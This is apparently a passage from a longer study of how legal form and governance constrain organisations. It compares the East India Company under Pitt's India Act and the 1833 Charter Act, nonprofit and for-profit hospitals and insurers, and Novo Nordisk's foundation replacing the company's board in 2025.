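The Company had about 2,000 shareholders, according to *The East India Company 1784-1834* (Philips, 1940). A holding of £1,000 gave one vote in a ballot, and £10,000 or more gave four, the maximum. Shareholders elected twenty-four directors, who served for four years and then stood down for one. The sitting directors circulated a list of the colleagues they wanted back, and the shareholders nearly always accepted it. In practice about thirty men held their seats for life, much like a nonprofit board that chooses its own successors.

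Some people bought the Company's stock for its steady dividend. Others, often men who had come home rich from India, wanted influence and a directorship, which would let them nominate young men to posts in India. Parliament fixed the dividend at 8% in 1784 and 10½% in 1793, so the law limited shareholders' profits during most of the Company's expansion.

### What the Act of 1784 forbade

Section 34 of the East India Company Act of 1784, better known as Pitt's India Act, declared that "schemes of conquest and extension of dominion in India" were "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation". It barred the governor-general, who headed the Company's government in Calcutta, and his council from declaring war, beginning hostilities, or making a treaty that committed them to fight or to guarantee another ruler's territory, without express orders from the directors or from a secret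 committee of up to three directors.

The Company's government in Calcutta could go to war without London's permission if an enemy had attacked, or was actually preparing to attack, the British in India, a dependent prince or a state that the Company had promised to defend. Even then it could fight only that enemy, and it had to send London its reasons by the fastest means available. The Company's governments in Madras and Bombay needed permission from Calcutta or London, except in a sudden emergency.

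The Act also set a Board of Control over the directors. The king appointed up to six privy councillors to it, including a secretary of state and the chancellor of the exchequer. The directors had to show their dispatches on civil and military government to the Board, which could change them before they went to India. Shareholders could no longer overturn directors' decisions that the Board had approved. The Board could send secret orders on war, peace and negotiations with Indian states through the committee of three, which had to pass them on without telling the other directors. The directors kept the right to appoint officials, and either they or the king could recall a governor-general.

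Together, these provisions left conquest lawful if London ordered it. Ministers could start a war through three directors without the other twenty-one or any shareholder knowing. Section 34 contains no penalty and no rule about what the Company could keep after a lawful war. It also does not cover territory gained without fighting, such as when a ruler ceded a province under pressure or died without an heir.

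### What the Company took, and who held back

The Company's main gains in India after the Act were as follows:

| Years | Territory | Who decided | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1792 | Part of Mysore | Cornwallis, governor-general | War with Mysore's ruler, Tipu Sultan |
| 1799–1801 | Tanjore, the Carnatic and about half of Awadh | Wellesley, with the directors' doubtful approval | Alleged disloyalty, and pressure on allied rulers |
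| 1803 | Delhi, Agra and other lands under Maratha control | Wellesley | War with the Marathas, a confederacy of western and central India |
| 1817–19 | The lands of the Marathas' leader and part of Nagpur | The Marquess of Hastings, governor-general | War that followed raids on British territory |
| 1843 | Sind | Ellenborough, governor-general | War, without adequate justification in Keith's view |
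| 1848–54 | Satara, Jhansi and the rest of Nagpur | Dalhousie, governor-general | No heir whom the Company would recognise |
| 1849 | Punjab | Dalhousie | The second of two wars |
| 1856 | The rest of Awadh | Dalhousie, with authority from London | Alleged misgovernment |

Some governors-general did hold back, although this list could be used to argue that the clause had no effect. Keith comes close to that view when he writes that Parliament disavowed ideas of dominion but "facts proved too strong to be resisted", yet his own account includes two examples of restraint. John Shore, who governed from 1793 to 1798, strictly obeyed the instruction not to interfere in Indian politics. In 1795 he let the Marathas defeat the Nizam of Hyderabad, the ruler of a large southern state friendly to the British. George Barlow, who took over in 1805, kept the peace with the Marathas by leaving them free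 to deal with the Rajput states as they pleased. Both gave up influence the Company could have had, and Keith attributes their restraint to the policy laid down in London.

Wellesley governed between them and did the opposite. He and Shore worked under the same law, the same kind of board and the same limit on dividends, so none of these can explain why they acted differently. Shore's restraint also did not last. The Nizam came under French influence, which gave Wellesley a reason to intervene in Hyderabad. The directors tired of Wellesley's wars and secured his recall, but the Company kept most of what he had taken.

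### The bargain of 1833

By the late 1820s the Company made a profit from trade but a loss from governing India. Philips reports that its trade with China, chiefly in tea, had earned more than £1 million a year on average since 1814. The Indian government's deficit averaged about £2.9 million a year in the five years to 1829. Between 1814 and 1829 the directors transferred nearly £4.8 million of surplus trading profit to the Indian side of the accounts. Merchants in Liverpool, Glasgow and other ports wanted the China trade for themselves, and opponents of the monopoly sent Parliament 257 petitions in 1829–30 alone.

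The British Parliament's *Government of India Act, 1833*, also called the Charter Act, ended the Company's monopoly and required it to close its commercial business and sell its trading assets. The Company would govern India until 1854, but it had to hold its property in trust for the Crown, for the service of the Indian government, and had no claim to any profit beyond the dividend. The dividend stayed at 10½% but was now paid from Indian taxes, with a special fund as further security for shareholders. Someone with £1,000 of stock would receive £105 a year whether the Company gained or lost territory.

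The Company's shareholders now had a minimum return as well as a maximum, which made them something like lenders. OpenAI's first investors also had a cap on their returns, but they could still lose their money. Any surplus the Company made stayed with the government of India, whose officials could spend it on armies and administration, so the Company resembled a nonprofit that owed a fixed annuity to its former owners.

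Lenders have little to gain from conquest and may fear that an expensive war will ruin the borrower. The Company's shareholders were in a poor position to act on such fears. They had already lost their veto and were losing interest as the Company's commercial privileges disappeared. The directors had once dreaded the radical politician Joseph Hume's annual scrutiny of the accounts, but by 1828, according to Philips, only a handful of shareholders came to meetings, which seldom lasted more than fifteen minutes. During the negotiations over the Act, shareholders cared mainly about the dividend.

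To check ministers' power, the directors asked for the right to appeal to Parliament when they disagreed with the Board on important policy. They argued that publicity was the most effective restraint on the Board. Charles Grant, the Board's president, refused to discuss the proposal, and the directors gave way for fear of losing their patronage. The men responsible for supervising the government of India were also looking for posts in it. Grant hoped to become governor-general. He did not, but his brother became governor of Bombay, and Thomas Macaulay, the Board's secretary, who steered the bill through the Commons, took a seat on the council in Calcutta.

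### From the fixed dividend to the Crown

If shareholders' desire for profit had driven the conquests, a guaranteed dividend should have slowed them, but the Company took Sind within ten years of the Act and Punjab six years later. The directors recalled Ellenborough in 1844, against the cabinet's wishes, but kept Sind.

Dalhousie also annexed states without a war, by refusing to recognise an adopted heir when a ruler died. The Company had usually gained influence over such states long before. The Victorian Web describes how its Residents, the agents it posted to Indian courts, exercised influence by treaty until an opportunity to annex arose. Warren Hastings, then governor-general, described this process in Awadh in a 1777 letter that Keith reprints. Under a treaty of protection, Awadh had paid for a brigade of Company troops that it was free to dismiss. By the time Hastings wrote, the payments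 had exhausted its treasury, it could not afford its own army, and it would have been defenceless if the brigade had left. Dalhousie annexed what remained of Awadh in 1856.

The British Parliament's *Charter Act 1853* cut the number of Company directors to eighteen and allowed the Crown to appoint three of them at first and eventually six. The Crown's directors did not have to answer to shareholders, but the Act required them to have served in India for ten years, so they came from among the officials who had run the expanding empire.

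In 1857 much of the Company's Bengal army mutinied and the revolt spread across northern India, with Awadh among its centres. Parliament transferred the government of India to the Crown the following year. Shareholders continued to receive the same dividend for about sixteen years, until 1874, although the Company no longer governed anything. The *East India Stock Dividend Redemption Act 1873* provided for the dividend to be redeemed and the Company dissolved.

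### Where the pressure to expand came from

The continued annexations suggest that shareholder profit was not their main cause. Even before 1784, the directors, whom shareholders elected, had tried to prevent wars. In 1777 Hastings complained that they had forbidden him to enter any war, however advantageous to the Company, but had also ordered him to help Bombay keep some land, which would mean fighting the strongest power in India. The directors wanted peace but did not want to give up what their officials had already taken.

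Officials in India had their own motives. Hastings feared the greed of individuals and "the emulation of those in actual power to surpass their predecessors". Cornwallis reduced the danger from greed by securing adequate salaries for the Company's officials, but the desire to surpass predecessors remained, and the British state encouraged it. Cornwallis, Wellesley and Dalhousie each became a marquess after a war that added territory. An ambitious governor-general could see that the Crown rewarded conquest, although Parliament had declared it dishonourable to the nation.

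Security was another motive. Keith describes Hastings as averse to conquest, yet Hastings wrote that the likeliest way to ensure peace was "to command all the means of war". The argument that power helps with almost any large aim applied even to a governor-general who sincerely wanted peace.

Slow communication gave these men freedom to act. A letter sent by sailing ship often took six months to reach London, and Hastings could not tell what the mood there would be when his arrived. By Dalhousie's time, steamships and the route through Egypt had cut the journey to less than two months, but annexation had not slowed. Distance helps to explain how a governor-general could take territory before asking London, but not why London usually kept it.

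The need for revenue may also have encouraged expansion, since a new province brought in land tax. Expansion was a doubtful way to balance the accounts, though, because decades of conquest had left the Indian government in deficit. After 1833 the government could no longer rely on profits from tea, and it also had to pay the dividend from taxes. The Charter Act may therefore have strengthened the government's financial motive for taking territory while removing the shareholders' motive.

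The clause's main enforcer, the Board of Control, changed with the government of the day, as History Home's *1784 India Act* points out, so its policy could change too. The reference article *Pitt's India Act* links the later move away from the declaration to the rise of Napoleon and French interest in India. The Charter Act preserved the Board's power to send secret orders about war. Ministers could authorise a war they favoured, or let a conquest stand if they learned of it afterwards.

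Nobody else was well placed to object. Section 34 gave Indian rulers no right to invoke it, and the shareholders had lost their veto. Parliament could impeach an official, but when it impeached Hastings over his conduct before and around the time of the Act, the trial lasted from 1788 to 1795 and ended in acquittal. The clause gave London grounds to restrain a governor-general but did not make London want to, and a minister who wanted to expand faced no independent enforcer.

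The case provides less evidence about profit caps. If shareholder profit was a minor cause of the conquests, limiting it could not have stopped them, but a cap might still matter in a company whose investors do drive its growth. Events after the Company lost power support the view that the enforcer's own wishes matter. In 1858 Queen Victoria proclaimed that the Crown wanted no more territory in India, and British governments largely stopped annexing princely states, whose rulers they had come to value as allies after the revolt. But in 1886, when ministers saw an advantage in it, Britain annexed Upper Burma to its Indian empire.

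## Hospitals and health insurers under nonprofit and for-profit ownership

American health care allows a comparison between legal forms that the East India Company's history does not, because the Company had no comparable counterpart with a different form. Nonprofit, for-profit and public hospitals treat similar patients in the same cities, and the same insurers and government programmes pay them. Many have also changed form. Cutler and Horwitz, two health-care researchers, count 330 nonprofit hospitals, out of about 5,000, that became for-profit between 1970 and 1995.

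Most of the research concerns market power, the ability to raise prices without losing so many customers that the increase becomes unprofitable. A hospital gains market power when a nearby competitor closes or merges with it. If the nondistribution constraint weakens the motive to overcharge, nonprofits should use less of their market power than for-profits.

### The merger in Grand Rapids

A federal court accepted this idea in *Federal Trade Commission v. Butterworth Health Corp* (1996). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, wanted to stop a merger between Butterworth and Blodgett, the two largest of the four general hospitals in Grand Rapids, Michigan. Both were prosperous nonprofits, and their boards had voted unanimously for the merger.

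The FTC's economist, Keith Leffler, estimated that the merged hospital would have 47–65% of general inpatient care in the area and 65–70% of basic inpatient care. He also calculated that the merger would raise the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of competitors' market shares, by at least 1,064 points, to at least 2,767. Four equal hospitals would score 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopolist would score 100² = 10,000. The FTC's guidelines treated a merger as likely to create market power if it raised the index by more than 100 points to above 1,800.

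Judge David McKeague agreed that the merged hospital would have substantial market power, but he thought it unlikely to use that power against patients. He relied partly on William Lynk, an economist who testified for the hospitals. Lynk had compared hospitals in California and found that nonprofits with larger market shares charged lower prices on balance. He and Leffler then both found lower prices in Michigan's more concentrated markets. Leffler also found higher profit margins there, and suggested that many of these markets might be rural places with low costs. The main weakness of Lynk's method is that it compares different hospitals at one time, so a small-town hospital with no competitors can appear to be choosing not to use its market power when its prices are low because it pays low wages.

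Lynk also suggested that a nonprofit run by local people may behave like a consumer cooperative, which has no reason to overcharge because its customers own it. Blodgett's chairman ran a large bank, and Butterworth's chairman had co-founded Amway, the area's largest employer. Employees of both companies depended on these hospitals. The FTC replied that directors quickly become loyal to their institution, and that both hospitals had been earning above-average profits. McKeague took the profits as a sign of good management, since the hospitals' prices were below average.

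The hospitals also offered to freeze their list prices for three years and to keep increases to the rate of inflation for another four. They promised to aim for a profit margin no higher than the average among the most profitable quarter of hospital systems, then about 7–8%. McKeague made them sign a consent decree to this effect before he would let the merger go ahead. The case is therefore a poor test of incentives, because if prices later stayed flat, the decree could explain it as well as the nonprofit form could.

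The opinion contains better evidence on whether nonprofits want to grow. Before the merger talks, Blodgett planned a $187 million replacement hospital. A commission of 23 citizens advised against it because the area already had enough hospital space. McKeague was nevertheless certain that if he blocked the merger, Blodgett would build and Butterworth would respond by renovating and probably expanding its own buildings, which he called a "medical arms race". Both hospitals were ready to spend heavily to keep up with each other, even though neither had shareholders and both had the public-spirited boards that he praised.

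Federal agencies lost six hospital merger cases in a row between 1994 and 1999, according to *The Continuing Saga of Hospital Merger Enforcement* (2019). Courts usually ruled against the agencies because the judges thought they had defined the local market too narrowly. Judge McKeague accepted the FTC's market definition and still ruled for the hospitals, so his decision depended much more than most on their nonprofit status. Quintana (2019) reports that the FTC's success in blocking hospital mergers changed dramatically after 2006.

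### Prices in Santa Cruz after a merger

Comparing prices before and after a merger is a more direct test, because the hospitals are the same in both periods. *The Competitive Effects of Not-for-Profit Hospital Mergers* (Vita and Sacher, 2001) examines a merger in Santa Cruz, California. In March 1990 Dominican, a nonprofit hospital in a Catholic chain, bought the city's only other hospital, a for-profit called Community. Within five months it turned Community into a nursing and rehabilitation home. The only other general hospital in the county was Watsonville Community, a locally run nonprofit 14 miles away. Dominican's share of patient-days in the county rose from 62% to about 73%. The deal was too small for the law to require advance notice to the FTC, which would otherwise have tried to block it.

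On Lynk's theory, Watsonville was the kind of hospital least likely to exploit its patients. It should have kept its own prices down and so limited what Dominican could charge. Vita and Sacher measured each hospital's average revenue per privately insured admission, after discounts and inflation, in every quarter from 1986 to 1996. They then estimated the change after the merger in several ways:

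| Estimated change per admission after the merger | Dominican | Watsonville |
|---|---|---|
| Price, allowing only for the existing trend | +$696 | +$1,843 |
| Price, also allowing for patients' conditions, wages and other local factors | +$750 | +$496 |
| Price relative to 16 similar hospitals, with the same allowances | +$1,005 | +$672 |
| Cost relative to the same 16 hospitals | +$173 | +$79 |

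The 16 hospitals were similar in size, were in less urbanised parts of California, and had no mergers in their counties. Relative to them, Dominican's price rose by about 23% of its average price over the whole period, and Watsonville's by about 17%. If the merger had no effect, chance would produce differences this large about 6% of the time for Dominican and 10% for Watsonville, which most researchers would consider suggestive but not firm evidence.

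Two findings suggest that better care does not explain the higher prices. Better care usually costs more to provide, but Vita and Sacher found no statistically significant rise in either hospital's costs. If local care had improved, a larger proportion of the county's patients would also be expected to choose a local hospital, but that proportion did not rise.

An earthquake that struck the area in October 1989 is harder to rule out. It came only two quarters before the first full quarter after the merger, so its effects can hardly be separated from the merger's in the data. Vita and Sacher doubt that the earthquake reduced Watsonville's capacity, because the hospital treated more patients afterwards.

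The study covers one merger and has no comparable merger between for-profit hospitals. It gives evidence that nonprofits use market power when they get it, but it cannot show whether a for-profit owner would have raised prices further. Vita worked for the FTC, whereas Lynk testified for the hospitals.

A California Health Care Foundation review (2021) of studies of mergers between hospitals in the same market found that prices rose at both nonprofits and for-profits, in some cases by 20% or more. The USC Schaeffer Center found that between 2012 and 2018, prices rose 31% at California's for-profit hospital systems and 13% at its nonprofit and public systems. These systems may also have differed in location, size and bargaining position, so legal form may account for only part of the gap.

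### Charity care and payments for treating the poor

A nonprofit hospital could use market power to charge insured patients more and spend the money on people who cannot pay. Competition authorities might then have a reason to leave it alone. In *Antitrust Treatment of Nonprofits*, Capps, Carlton and David (2020) used detailed data on California hospitals and found no evidence that nonprofits that gained market power were more likely than for-profits to give more charity care or offer unprofitable services.

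The result from Capps and colleagues is consistent with nonprofits being more charitable in general. Suppose that nonprofits spend 3% of their revenue on charity care and for-profits 2%, however much competition they face. A merger between two nonprofits would then not raise the share they spend on charity care. *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* found that nonprofits did give significantly more uncompensated care than for-profits, although the two groups faced similar market concentration. The main limits of the Capps result are that it covers a single state and that a failure to find an effect does not rule out a small one.

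*Antitrust in Nonprofit Sector*, a theoretical paper, argues that competition law has the same justification for nonprofit and for-profit organisations. When a seller with market power raises its price, some people go without a service they would have bought at cost, and they lose as much if the seller is a charity.

In *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, the economist Mark Duggan compared how for-profit, nonprofit and public hospitals in California responded to a federal programme that paid extra to hospitals treating many poor patients. The payments came to several billion dollars in the first five years, according to *Federal Spending Brings No Extra Care*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Nonprofits responded to the financial incentives as strongly as for-profits did, and Duggan concluded that the people running them were no more altruistic than those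 running for-profits. Public hospitals behaved differently because local governments cut their subsidies when the hospitals' revenue rose, which might have left the hospitals little of the extra money to spend.

The equal response of nonprofit and for-profit hospitals is hard to interpret by itself, because a charity and a profit-seeker would both treat more poor patients if paid to. How the hospitals used the money is better evidence. The programme existed to increase care for the poor, but NBER reports that almost none of the money paid for additional medical care, and Duggan found no improvement in poor patients' health. Nonprofit managers who put their hospital's purpose first could have spent it on care. However, the evidence comes from a single programme in one state, and other payment rules might have produced a wider gap between the two forms.

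In a second study, *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-for-Profit Hospitals*, Duggan found that nonprofits in areas with many for-profit hospitals responded more strongly to the same payments than other nonprofits did. He thought stronger competition was probably the reason, and differences in the hospitals' finances did not explain the result. Their governing boards also varied with the area, which he took as evidence that for-profit neighbours make nonprofits more profit-oriented. This resembles amoral drift, except that these hospitals had no shareholders who could sell to a bidder. Losing patients to competitors may have put enough pressure on them without the threat of a takeover.

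Duggan's later work suggests that the move from public to private ownership matters more. *When public hospitals go private, low-income patients lose*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, describes his and his colleagues' findings on public hospitals taken over by private owners, whether nonprofit or for-profit. Admissions fell by 8.5%, full-time staff by 8% and the number of employed physicians by 30%. A public hospital answers to a local government that can cover its losses, but a private nonprofit usually has nobody to cover them.

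### Hospitals that became for-profit

Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals are hard to compare because they often operate in different places and serve different patients, and no statistical adjustment captures every difference. Studies of hospitals that convert from one form to the other avoid part of this problem by following the same hospital before and after the change.

In the best-known study, Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha examined whether patients suffer when a nonprofit hospital becomes for-profit. They compared 237 hospitals that converted with 631 similar hospitals that did not, using the records of patients in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, according to HealthDay's *Hospital Conversion to For-Profit Status Ups Financial Margins* (2014). Profit margins improved at the converting hospitals. Quality of care, death rates and the proportion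 of poor or minority patients did not change relative to the other hospitals. Jha told the Harvard Gazette that the choice between nonprofit and for-profit status is "a distraction" for anyone trying to improve hospital care.

Most earlier research used data from the 1990s and generally linked conversion to higher death rates as well as higher margins, according to *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?*, an article on the health-policy blog The Incidental Economist. The earlier and later studies cover different hospitals in different periods, so the later findings do not show that the earlier ones were wrong. Conversion may have become safer, or a different sort of hospital may have begun to convert.

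Hospitals do not convert to for-profit status at random, which matters when estimating the effect of legal form. The 237 in the later study had struggled as nonprofits, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Hospitals that switch to for-profit status do not harm patient care*. AJMC's *Financial, Clinical Outcomes for Hospitals Converting to For-Profit Status* (2014) adds that most were small or medium-sized.

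A struggling hospital would probably have changed even if it had not converted. It might have cut services, closed, or recovered from a bad year. Joynt and her colleagues matched each converting hospital with similar ones, but researchers can match only on what they can observe. For example, a board may sell because it knows that its best surgeons are about to leave, which no database records.

Conversion also tends to bring new money and managers. Suppose a buyer's investment prevents ten deaths a year and its cost-cutting causes ten. Death rates would stay the same, and a study would find no harm. To isolate the effect of the profit motive, a researcher would have to know how the hospital would have done as a nonprofit with the same money.

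Financial trouble may also have changed these hospitals before they converted. If Warren is right that nonprofits come to resemble for-profit firms as their finances worsen, a hospital close to failure already watches its spending closely, and becoming for-profit changes little. We could then infer little from the result about a nonprofit with plenty of money, and even less about the case suggested by Glaeser and Shleifer's model, in which an organisation converts because its expected profits have become very large.

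David Cutler, who helped count the early conversions, told the Times Republican in 2016 that for-profits "are good at sniffing out what's profitable", which worried him because profitable care is not necessarily valuable to society. But he also pointed out that the converted hospitals had been struggling, and that conversion let them cover their costs without worse results for patients.

Medicare sets its own payment rates, so a hospital cannot raise its prices for Medicare patients. A study of these patients' health also cannot show whether a hospital began to charge private insurers more after it converted.

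### Recent studies of hospital ownership

*Corporate behavior when running the firm for stakeholders* (2025) sets out two predictions about how a for-profit orientation affects a hospital. A hospital that starts serving shareholders may drop unprofitable services that its community values, or it may become efficient enough to improve both its finances and its services. To test these predictions, researchers need a cause of conversion unrelated to the hospital's own condition, which a change in state law can provide. If a state makes conversion easier, some hospitals convert that would otherwise have stayed nonprofit, and researchers can compare them with similar hospitals in states that did not change the law.

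Private equity firms buy companies with investors' money and usually aim to sell them at a profit within several years. Unlike the conversions in the Joynt study, their purchases include both nonprofit and for-profit hospitals, so all the hospitals get a new owner but only some lose their nonprofit status. *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health* looked at childbirth among patients in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Before the purchase, the nonprofits handled about 14% of these births in their region and the for-profits about 11%. Afterwards the share fell by 15% at the former nonprofits and by 6% at the for-profits.

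These declines would bring the two groups to about 12% and 10%, much closer together than before. This would make sense if the nonprofits had been accepting patients whose care paid too little to attract a profit-seeking owner, and stopped when the owner changed. However, the comparison covers a subgroup of a larger study, and private equity owners may press harder for quick returns than other for-profit owners do.

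The beliefs of a nonprofit hospital's owner can also affect which services the hospital offers. *Mission vs. Margin* followed hospitals before and after Catholic health systems bought them and compared them with hospitals that nobody bought. The share offering chaplaincy rose by about 10 percentage points more among the hospitals they bought, with a range of uncertainty from about 1 to 19 points. This shows that hospitals in the same legal category can pursue different aims, but not that these owners would give up much money for their purpose, since a chaplain costs little compared with an emergency ward.

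Other recent work compares for-profits and nonprofits without following conversions, and its results are mixed. In the study of nurse staffing, 71% of nurses at for-profit hospitals said that staffing levels were unsafe, compared with 54% at nonprofits, and the for-profits had substantially higher operating margins. *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* compared heart-attack patients at the two kinds of hospital. For-profits spent about $4,300 less on the first admission, and slightly fewer of their patients died in hospital (6.26% compared with 6.53%), but more were readmitted within 30 days. For-profits seem to economise more, but whether their patients do better or worse depends on the outcome measured. Neither study can show that ownership caused the differences, because patients are not assigned to hospitals at random.

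### Premiums after Blue Cross plans converted

Health insurers provide the clearest evidence that a change of legal form altered the use of market power. Blue Cross and Blue Shield is a federation of local insurers, many of them nonprofits with a large share of their home market. In *Does It Matter if Your Health Insurer Is For Profit?*, Dafny (2019) studied whether premiums rose after affiliates in 11 states, covering 28 local markets, became for-profit. An earlier version, which she wrote with Subramaniam Ramanarayanan, used data on employer-provided insurance from 1997 to 2009, according to The Incidental Economist.

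The 2012 version found no significant effect on average premiums across all the markets, but premiums rose where the converting insurer had a substantial market share. The published study found that rival insurers in those markets raised their premiums too. More people there also enrolled in Medicaid, which Dafny interpreted as families losing private insurance and turning to the public programme. She concluded that for-profit insurers are more likely than nonprofits to use market power when they have it.

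Market share determines how many customers an insurer loses by raising its price. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 members, makes $50 a month on each, or $50,000 in all, and is considering raising the premium by $20. If it has many competitors, half the members may leave, and it would make 500 × $70 = $35,000. Even an owner who cared only about profit would not raise the premium. If it dominates the market, only a tenth may leave, and it would make 900 × $70 = $63,000. A for-profit owner then has good reason to raise the premium, while a nonprofit's managers, who cannot keep the extra $13,000, may choose not to.

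Conversion therefore changes nothing for the first insurer but raises prices at the second. This also explains the rivals' behaviour, since they can charge more and still keep their customers when the dominant insurer becomes more expensive.

This comes close to meeting the test that an organisation should give up something valuable under one legal form and stop doing so under another. Before they converted to for-profit ownership, the large nonprofit insurers apparently charged less than they could have, given their market share and how few alternatives their customers had.

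The insurers chose to convert, so selection bias remains a problem. It is less severe than in the hospital studies because each conversion affected several local markets in which the insurer had different shares. An insurer's general troubles would probably have affected all its markets, whereas premiums rose only where its share was large. But large insurers may differ from small ones in other ways, and conversion may also have brought in new managers. The paper lists quality, innovation and the selection of healthier customers as subjects still to study, in a passage quoted by the American Hospital Association (2019), an industry lobby group. If the for-profit insurers improved their service, the higher premiums may have paid for that improvement.

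### How ownership, competition and payment rules interact

The nonprofits in Santa Cruz used their market power, while the nonprofit insurers held back. Both results can hold if nonprofits use only part of their market power. Let *M* be the largest price increase that would be profitable, given the competition, and suppose that a for-profit raises its price by all of *M* and a nonprofit by a fraction *t* of it. A merger that creates market power then raises a nonprofit's price by *tM*. If the nonprofit later becomes for-profit, its price rises by another (1 − *t*)*M*.

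With *t* = 0.6 and *M* = $1,000, the merger adds $600 and the conversion another $400. If competition keeps *M* down to $50, the conversion adds only $20, which would probably be too small to detect in a statistical study. This would explain why Dafny found no average effect but did find a rise where insurers were large. McKeague's decision rested on the assumption that *t* was close to zero. The evidence from Santa Cruz suggests that *t* is well above zero, and Dafny's evidence suggests that it is less than one. Nobody has measured *t* for the same organisations throughout, and it may differ between hospitals and insurers.

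Competition can thus hide a difference in motive, because a seller that cannot raise its price cannot show restraint. Payment rules can have the same effect. When Medicare fixes the price of an operation, neither nonprofit nor for-profit hospitals can overcharge for it. When a programme offers both the same bonus, both pursue it, because nonprofits also have uses for money. Legal form affected prices most clearly where an insurer faced weak competition and could set its own premiums, and it affected access most clearly where treating poor patients paid badly.

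These findings concern how organisations use market power more than whether they seek it. A nonprofit may charge less than its market power allows and still try hard to gain more. Butterworth and Blodgett wanted to merge into a hospital with about two-thirds of the city's basic inpatient care, and Dominican bought its only competitor in Santa Cruz. Low prices may even help a nonprofit gain market share, since they make it harder for competitors to take its customers.

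Price and market share also reflect only part of a hospital's power. A large hospital may influence local politics, employ much of a town's workforce and decide which doctors can practise there. None of these studies measures hospitals' political influence or how hard it is to remove the people in charge. The nonprofit form may increase the power of those people, because there are no shareholders to replace the board. McKeague thought that having prominent business leaders on the boards would make the merged hospital accountable. But this arrangement also put most of the city's hospital care under people who were already among its largest employers, and patients could not vote them out.

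## Owners and boards without a profit stake at Novo Nordisk and Ben and Jerry's

Unlike the nonprofit hospitals and insurers, which had no shareholders, the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk and the American ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's both have owners who want profits. But at both companies, people whose positions give them no share of those profits have held important control rights. At Novo Nordisk, they sit on the board of a foundation that can outvote all the other shareholders. At Ben & Jerry's, they were directors with a say over the brand and its social mission, while Unilever, a multinational, owned all the shares.

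### How a foundation controls Novo Nordisk

An industrial foundation is a self-governing body that owns a business but has no owners or members itself. Its founder cannot take back what he gave it. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* puts such foundations' share of Danish private business at 10%.

Novo Nordisk has two classes of shares. An A share carries ten times as many votes as a B share of the same value, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation owns all the A shares through an investment company, Novo Holdings. A shares make up about 24% of the company's share capital but carry about 76% of the votes. The foundation also holds some B shares, which bring its part of the capital to about 28%. Other investors therefore receive about 72% of the dividends but cannot outvote the foundation.

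The foundation's charter requires it to provide a stable basis for the business and research of the companies it controls, and to support scientific, humanitarian and social purposes. The charter also forbids selling the A shares. The foundation's board chooses its own successors, except for a few members elected by the companies' employees. A Danish state authority supervises the foundation.

No bidder can buy a majority of Novo Nordisk's votes, so the company is safe from the takeovers that drive amoral drift in Hart and Zingales's account. The foundation still has a reason to want profit, because dividends fund its grants. Its board members receive none of that money personally, but they can give away more if Novo Nordisk grows.

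### How foundation-owned companies perform

Standard economic theory predicts that foundation-owned companies will be inefficient, since nobody with their own money at stake can replace the people in charge. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has tested this prediction repeatedly. In *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (1996), he examined the accounts of the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992. To his surprise, foundation-owned companies did slightly better than companies with personal owners or dispersed shareholders. Other early studies, some of which also measured growth, found that foundation-owned companies did no worse on average. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* points out that managers and boards can manipulate the published accounts that some of these studies relied on.

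Thomsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, found that foundation-owned companies borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer than others. Copenhagen Business School reports that they last five times as long. Selection may explain part of this gap, because a founder is more likely to leave a foundation a thriving company than a failing one.

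Foundation-owned companies borrow little and survive for a long time, which suggests that they take fewer gambles. They can still grow, and Novo Nordisk was for a time the most valuable listed company in Europe. Their managers are also harder to remove, which gives them more power of one kind. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of studies from Scandinavia, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy and the United States, describes the model as financially sustainable and socially responsible. It adds that success depends on a climate of good governance, which nobody can take for granted.

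### The foundation replaces Novo Nordisk's board

In 2025 Novo Nordisk was trying to revive sales of its weight-loss drug Wegovy, and Mike Doustdar took over as chief executive in August. The board and the Novo Nordisk Foundation then disagreed about who should oversee the recovery. In a statement on 21 October, Novo Nordisk (2025) said the board had proposed adding a few directors with new skills and keeping the rest for continuity, while the foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration". According to a longer extract in Pharmaceutical Executive (2025), the board cited the foundation's majority of the votes when it agreed to call a shareholders' meeting.

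At the meeting on 14 November, the chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors stepped down. Deccan Herald's *Who's on Novo Nordisk's board after major shakeup* attributes this to a disagreement over strategy and lists those who stayed as four directors elected by employees and Kasim Kutay, the chief executive of Novo Holdings, the foundation's investment company. Kutay was therefore the only director elected by shareholders who remained.

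Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired both the foundation and Novo Holdings, succeeded Lund as chair of Novo Nordisk, a company he had run from 2000 to 2016. Novo Holdings announced that Lars Green, another member of the foundation's board, would replace Sørensen as chair of Novo Holdings. Sørensen planned to chair Novo Nordisk for two or three years. He told investors that the foundation did not want to be this involved in the long term, according to BioSpace's *Novo Foundation Replaces Pharma's Board, Revealing Deep Divisions Over Leadership*.

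The foundation's control was real as well as formal, since it needed only 24 days to replace the board. Novo Nordisk earned enough to fund itself, so it did not depend on new money from investors who might object. Existing shareholders who objected could sell their shares, but the buyers would have no more influence over the foundation than they did.

The foundation used this control for a commercial aim. One of its purposes under its charter is to keep the business stable, and a drugmaker that is falling behind in its most important market is not stable, so higher sales also served the foundation's purpose. For this reason, Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, treat Novo Nordisk as a company whose guardian and investors have closely aligned interests. The two might conflict over drug prices, since cheaper drugs would serve the charter's humanitarian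 purpose but reduce profits. The foundation mostly avoids this conflict by pursuing its humanitarian purposes through grants funded by the profits.

The foundation therefore had little reason to restrain Novo Nordisk in 2025. Its intervention shows that people with no personal claim on profit can be as impatient with weak sales as ordinary shareholders, and can have more power to act.

### The board that Unilever accepted

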